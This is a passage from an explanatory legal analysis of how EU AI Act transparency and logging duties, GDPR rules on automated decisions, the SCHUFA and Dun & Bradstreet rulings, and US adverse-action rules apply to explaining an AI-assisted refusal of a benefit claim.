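The Act's high-risk category includes systems used to assess whether people qualify for essential public benefits, as a Dutch parliamentary committee notes in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en Constitutionele toetsing* (2026). The organisation that develops such a system is its provider, and the one that uses it is its deployer. An agency that develops its own system and uses it is both provider and deployer.

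| Articles | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 19 | Provider | Build the system so that it logs events automatically, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 13 | Provider | Make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
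| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people that it is using the system in decisions about them |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role in a decision, and the main elements of that decision, to a person who asks |

Article 13 gives Prajescu and Confalonieri their best support, because it covers how providers design a system as well as what they say about it later. But it sets a goal without specifying how to reach it. The instructions have to describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so lawmakers evidently expected some systems to lack that ability. Article 14 also refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available" to the people overseeing a system, and SHAP is one such tool.

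An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), left the wording of all six articles unchanged but added a list of technologies that independent assessors of high-risk systems can specialise in, including expert systems, machine learning and generative AI. The list only helps authorities appoint assessors, but appointing them for generative AI would make little sense if only readable models could pass the assessment.

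Technical standards may eventually be more specific. Providers that follow the official ones can presume compliance with the corresponding parts of the Act. As of October 2026, standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025).

The rules on logs require less than an appeal official might hope. Article 12 requires logs that help people spot risks and monitor the system, but lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. An agency could argue that a log with the score of 0.40 and the refusal was enough, even if it left out the label on the payment. The minimum storage period is six months, so the agency would have to keep its 10 June logs until 10 December, which covers a hearing in November but not one postponed to January. The period also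 has to suit the system's purpose, so an agency whose decisions people can appeal should keep its logs for longer.

A very simple design might fall outside the Act, whose recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If officials chose the scorecard's points themselves and caseworkers entered the facts, the agency could probably avoid all these duties, but not if a language model read the bank statements.

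### What Article 86 gives the claimant, and when

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can apply even if a caseworker signed the decision. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, which shows the amended text, the affected person has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

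With either design, the agency could explain that its software had classified a payment as income, that the system had therefore recommended a refusal, and that a caseworker had confirmed the refusal, provided that the explanation was true. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. On that reading, a bare statement that "an AI system assisted in assessing your claim" would not be enough. BEUC represents European consumer organisations and campaigned for the right.

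Commentators disagree about when Article 86 starts to apply. The amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 12, 13, 14, 19 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the agency's, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the remaining provisions lawmakers had not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026.

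artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a page that predates the amendment, gives the same date. Prajescu and Confalonieri give 2 August 2027 instead. The original Act set that later date for AI built into regulated products, which Article 86 does not cover, so 2026 fits the text better.

But the right may have little practical effect yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of the Act. As amended, Article 111 also limits the Act's reach over high-risk systems already in service before the postponed date. The Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly from that date onwards. These include every stand-alone system now in use. Read literally, Article 111 exempts their operators from Article 86 as well. A claimant could argue that the exemption is meant for design and certification requirements,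 since the amendment's recitals explain it in those terms. A court may have to decide.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if this exemption covers them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Dutch committee warned that the wider exemption could encourage companies to put systems on the market before the deadline. If the agency replaced its network with a very different model in September 2028, it would probably have to comply from then on, almost two years before the 2030 date.

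### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already lets the claimant see the data the agency holds about her and have mistakes corrected, whatever kind of model the agency uses.

The GDPR also restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, the person affected explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. The person is then entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

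Someone who faces an automated decision based on a contract or consent also has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the decision. A benefit agency would normally rely on an authorising law instead. In its *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU Court of Justice held that such a law must provide at least the same three safeguards.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 may have limited effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Its main use may therefore be in cases where a person made the final decision with an AI system's help, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often do not cover.

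### *SCHUFA*: the score can be the decision

The *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21) began when a bank refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

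In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, OQ could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank did not know how the score was calculated. The ruling did not settle how far trade secrets could limit the explanation.

The benefit agency therefore cannot assume that a caseworker's signature exempts a refusal from these rules. If caseworkers confirm almost every refusal the network recommends, the claimant can argue that the score of 0.40 decided her case. If an outside company calculated the score, that company may owe her an explanation too.

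### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*: what the explanation must contain

The court addressed the content of explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, and CK spent years trying to find out why.

The court ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data. The explanation also had to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to explain the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

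That is a counterfactual explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet could produce one after the decision without examining the model's inner workings. This is hard to reconcile with Leonelli's view that post-hoc methods cannot satisfy EU law. He also writes, citing a 2017 article, that data protection rights are weak because they do not require faithful explanations. The words "actually applied" make that criticism less convincing today.

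The ruling also affects how the agency can use each kind of explanation. The agency could rerun the claim with the payment relabelled and report that the network would then have approved it. An attribution is riskier, because the agency might have to show that it matched what the network did. A letter written by a language model from only the file and the score would probably fail, however clear it was. The court did not assess SHAP or LIME, so national courts will have to decide how close an approximation has to be.

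An embedded design does not automatically meet the legal requirements either. A decision tree with ten thousand branches is an entirely faithful explanation, but sending all of it to the claimant would be like sending CK the formula. A scorecard's points would be clear enough, but if software had read the claimant's bank statement, that step would also have used her personal data, and the agency would have to go beyond the scorecard to explain it.

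Austrian law had generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a trade secret, but the court did not allow this blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. A benefit agency that buys its model should therefore make sure the contract lets it hand over this information, whether the model is a scorecard or a neural network, since a vendor could claim secrecy just as easily for either.

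### Refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, they must give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, but the lender does not have to explain how or why each factor counted against the applicant. These rules do not cover unemployment benefit.

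A lender with an opaque model can calculate attributions for a refused application, pick the inputs that lowered the score most and turn them into short reasons. If the attributions in the benefit example came from a lender's model, the notice would give one reason, because only the payment lowered the score. When more inputs lower the score, the lender has to choose which to include. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

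The commentary describes two ways for a lender to choose reasons from a scorecard. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each item with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and then report the items on which the applicant fell furthest below that average. The commentary also allows other methods that produce similar results.

Suppose an applicant gets 18 points for time in her current job, while applicants who just passed averaged 14 and all applicants averaged 30. Her time in the job is a possible reason for refusal if she is compared with all applicants, but not if she is compared with those who just passed. American law therefore allows more than one valid list of reasons for the same decision, even when the model is readable. SHAP's explanations also depend on the comparison chosen, so that dependence is not in itself a legal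 objection to using SHAP.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for these rules, warned that lenders cannot excuse vague or inaccurate reasons by pointing to the complexity of their models. It did not ban post-hoc methods, but noted that they only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may be impossible for some models. A second circular, in 2023, added that lenders cannot simply tick the closest reason on the regulator's sample form. For example, if a model marked someone down for their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

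The Bureau can withdraw guidance such as circulars more easily than a regulation. It withdrew 67 guidance documents at once in May 2025, so lenders should check whether a circular is still in force before relying on it. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

The American rules come closest to favouring readable models, because a lender cannot safely use a model whose explanations it cannot check. They still allow an opaque model if the lender can show that its attributions are accurate.

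### The refused claim under EU law

Suppose the agency refuses the claim on 10 June 2027, relying on a network it has used since 2025. The AI Act's duties on logs, transparency and oversight do not yet apply, and Article 86 may not help the claimant either. If the refusal was automated, or the caseworker merely approved the network's score, the claimant can ask for an explanation under the GDPR.

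The agency could write: "We treated €400 from M. Keller on 3 May as income. If we had treated it as a loan repayment, we would have approved your claim." It could send the same letter whether it used the network or a scorecard, as long as it had rerun the claim with the €400 as a loan repayment and confirmed the result. The letter tells the claimant what to dispute and what would happen if she were right.

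The choice of design matters more if she asks what else counted against her. The agency can list every item on a scorecard and its points, but with the network it would have to test other inputs. If her postcode had also lowered the score, a letter that mentioned only the payment might not describe what the network "actually applied". The law allows either design here, but explaining the network takes more work and carries more risk.

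National administrative law may restrict the choice further. German social law, for example, requires an authority to state the main facts and legal grounds that led to its decision. "The payment lowered your score by 0.35" is not a legal ground, so the agency would have to say that the payment counted as income under the benefit rules and that this income ruled out the claim. If the network had weighed the payment against her contributions in a way the rules do not allow, an accurate explanation would show that the decision was unlawful.

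This is a stronger legal argument for explicit rules than anything in the AI Act, but it does not rule out an opaque network. The agency could use one to select claims for closer review, provided that a caseworker then decided under the benefit rules whether the payment was income.
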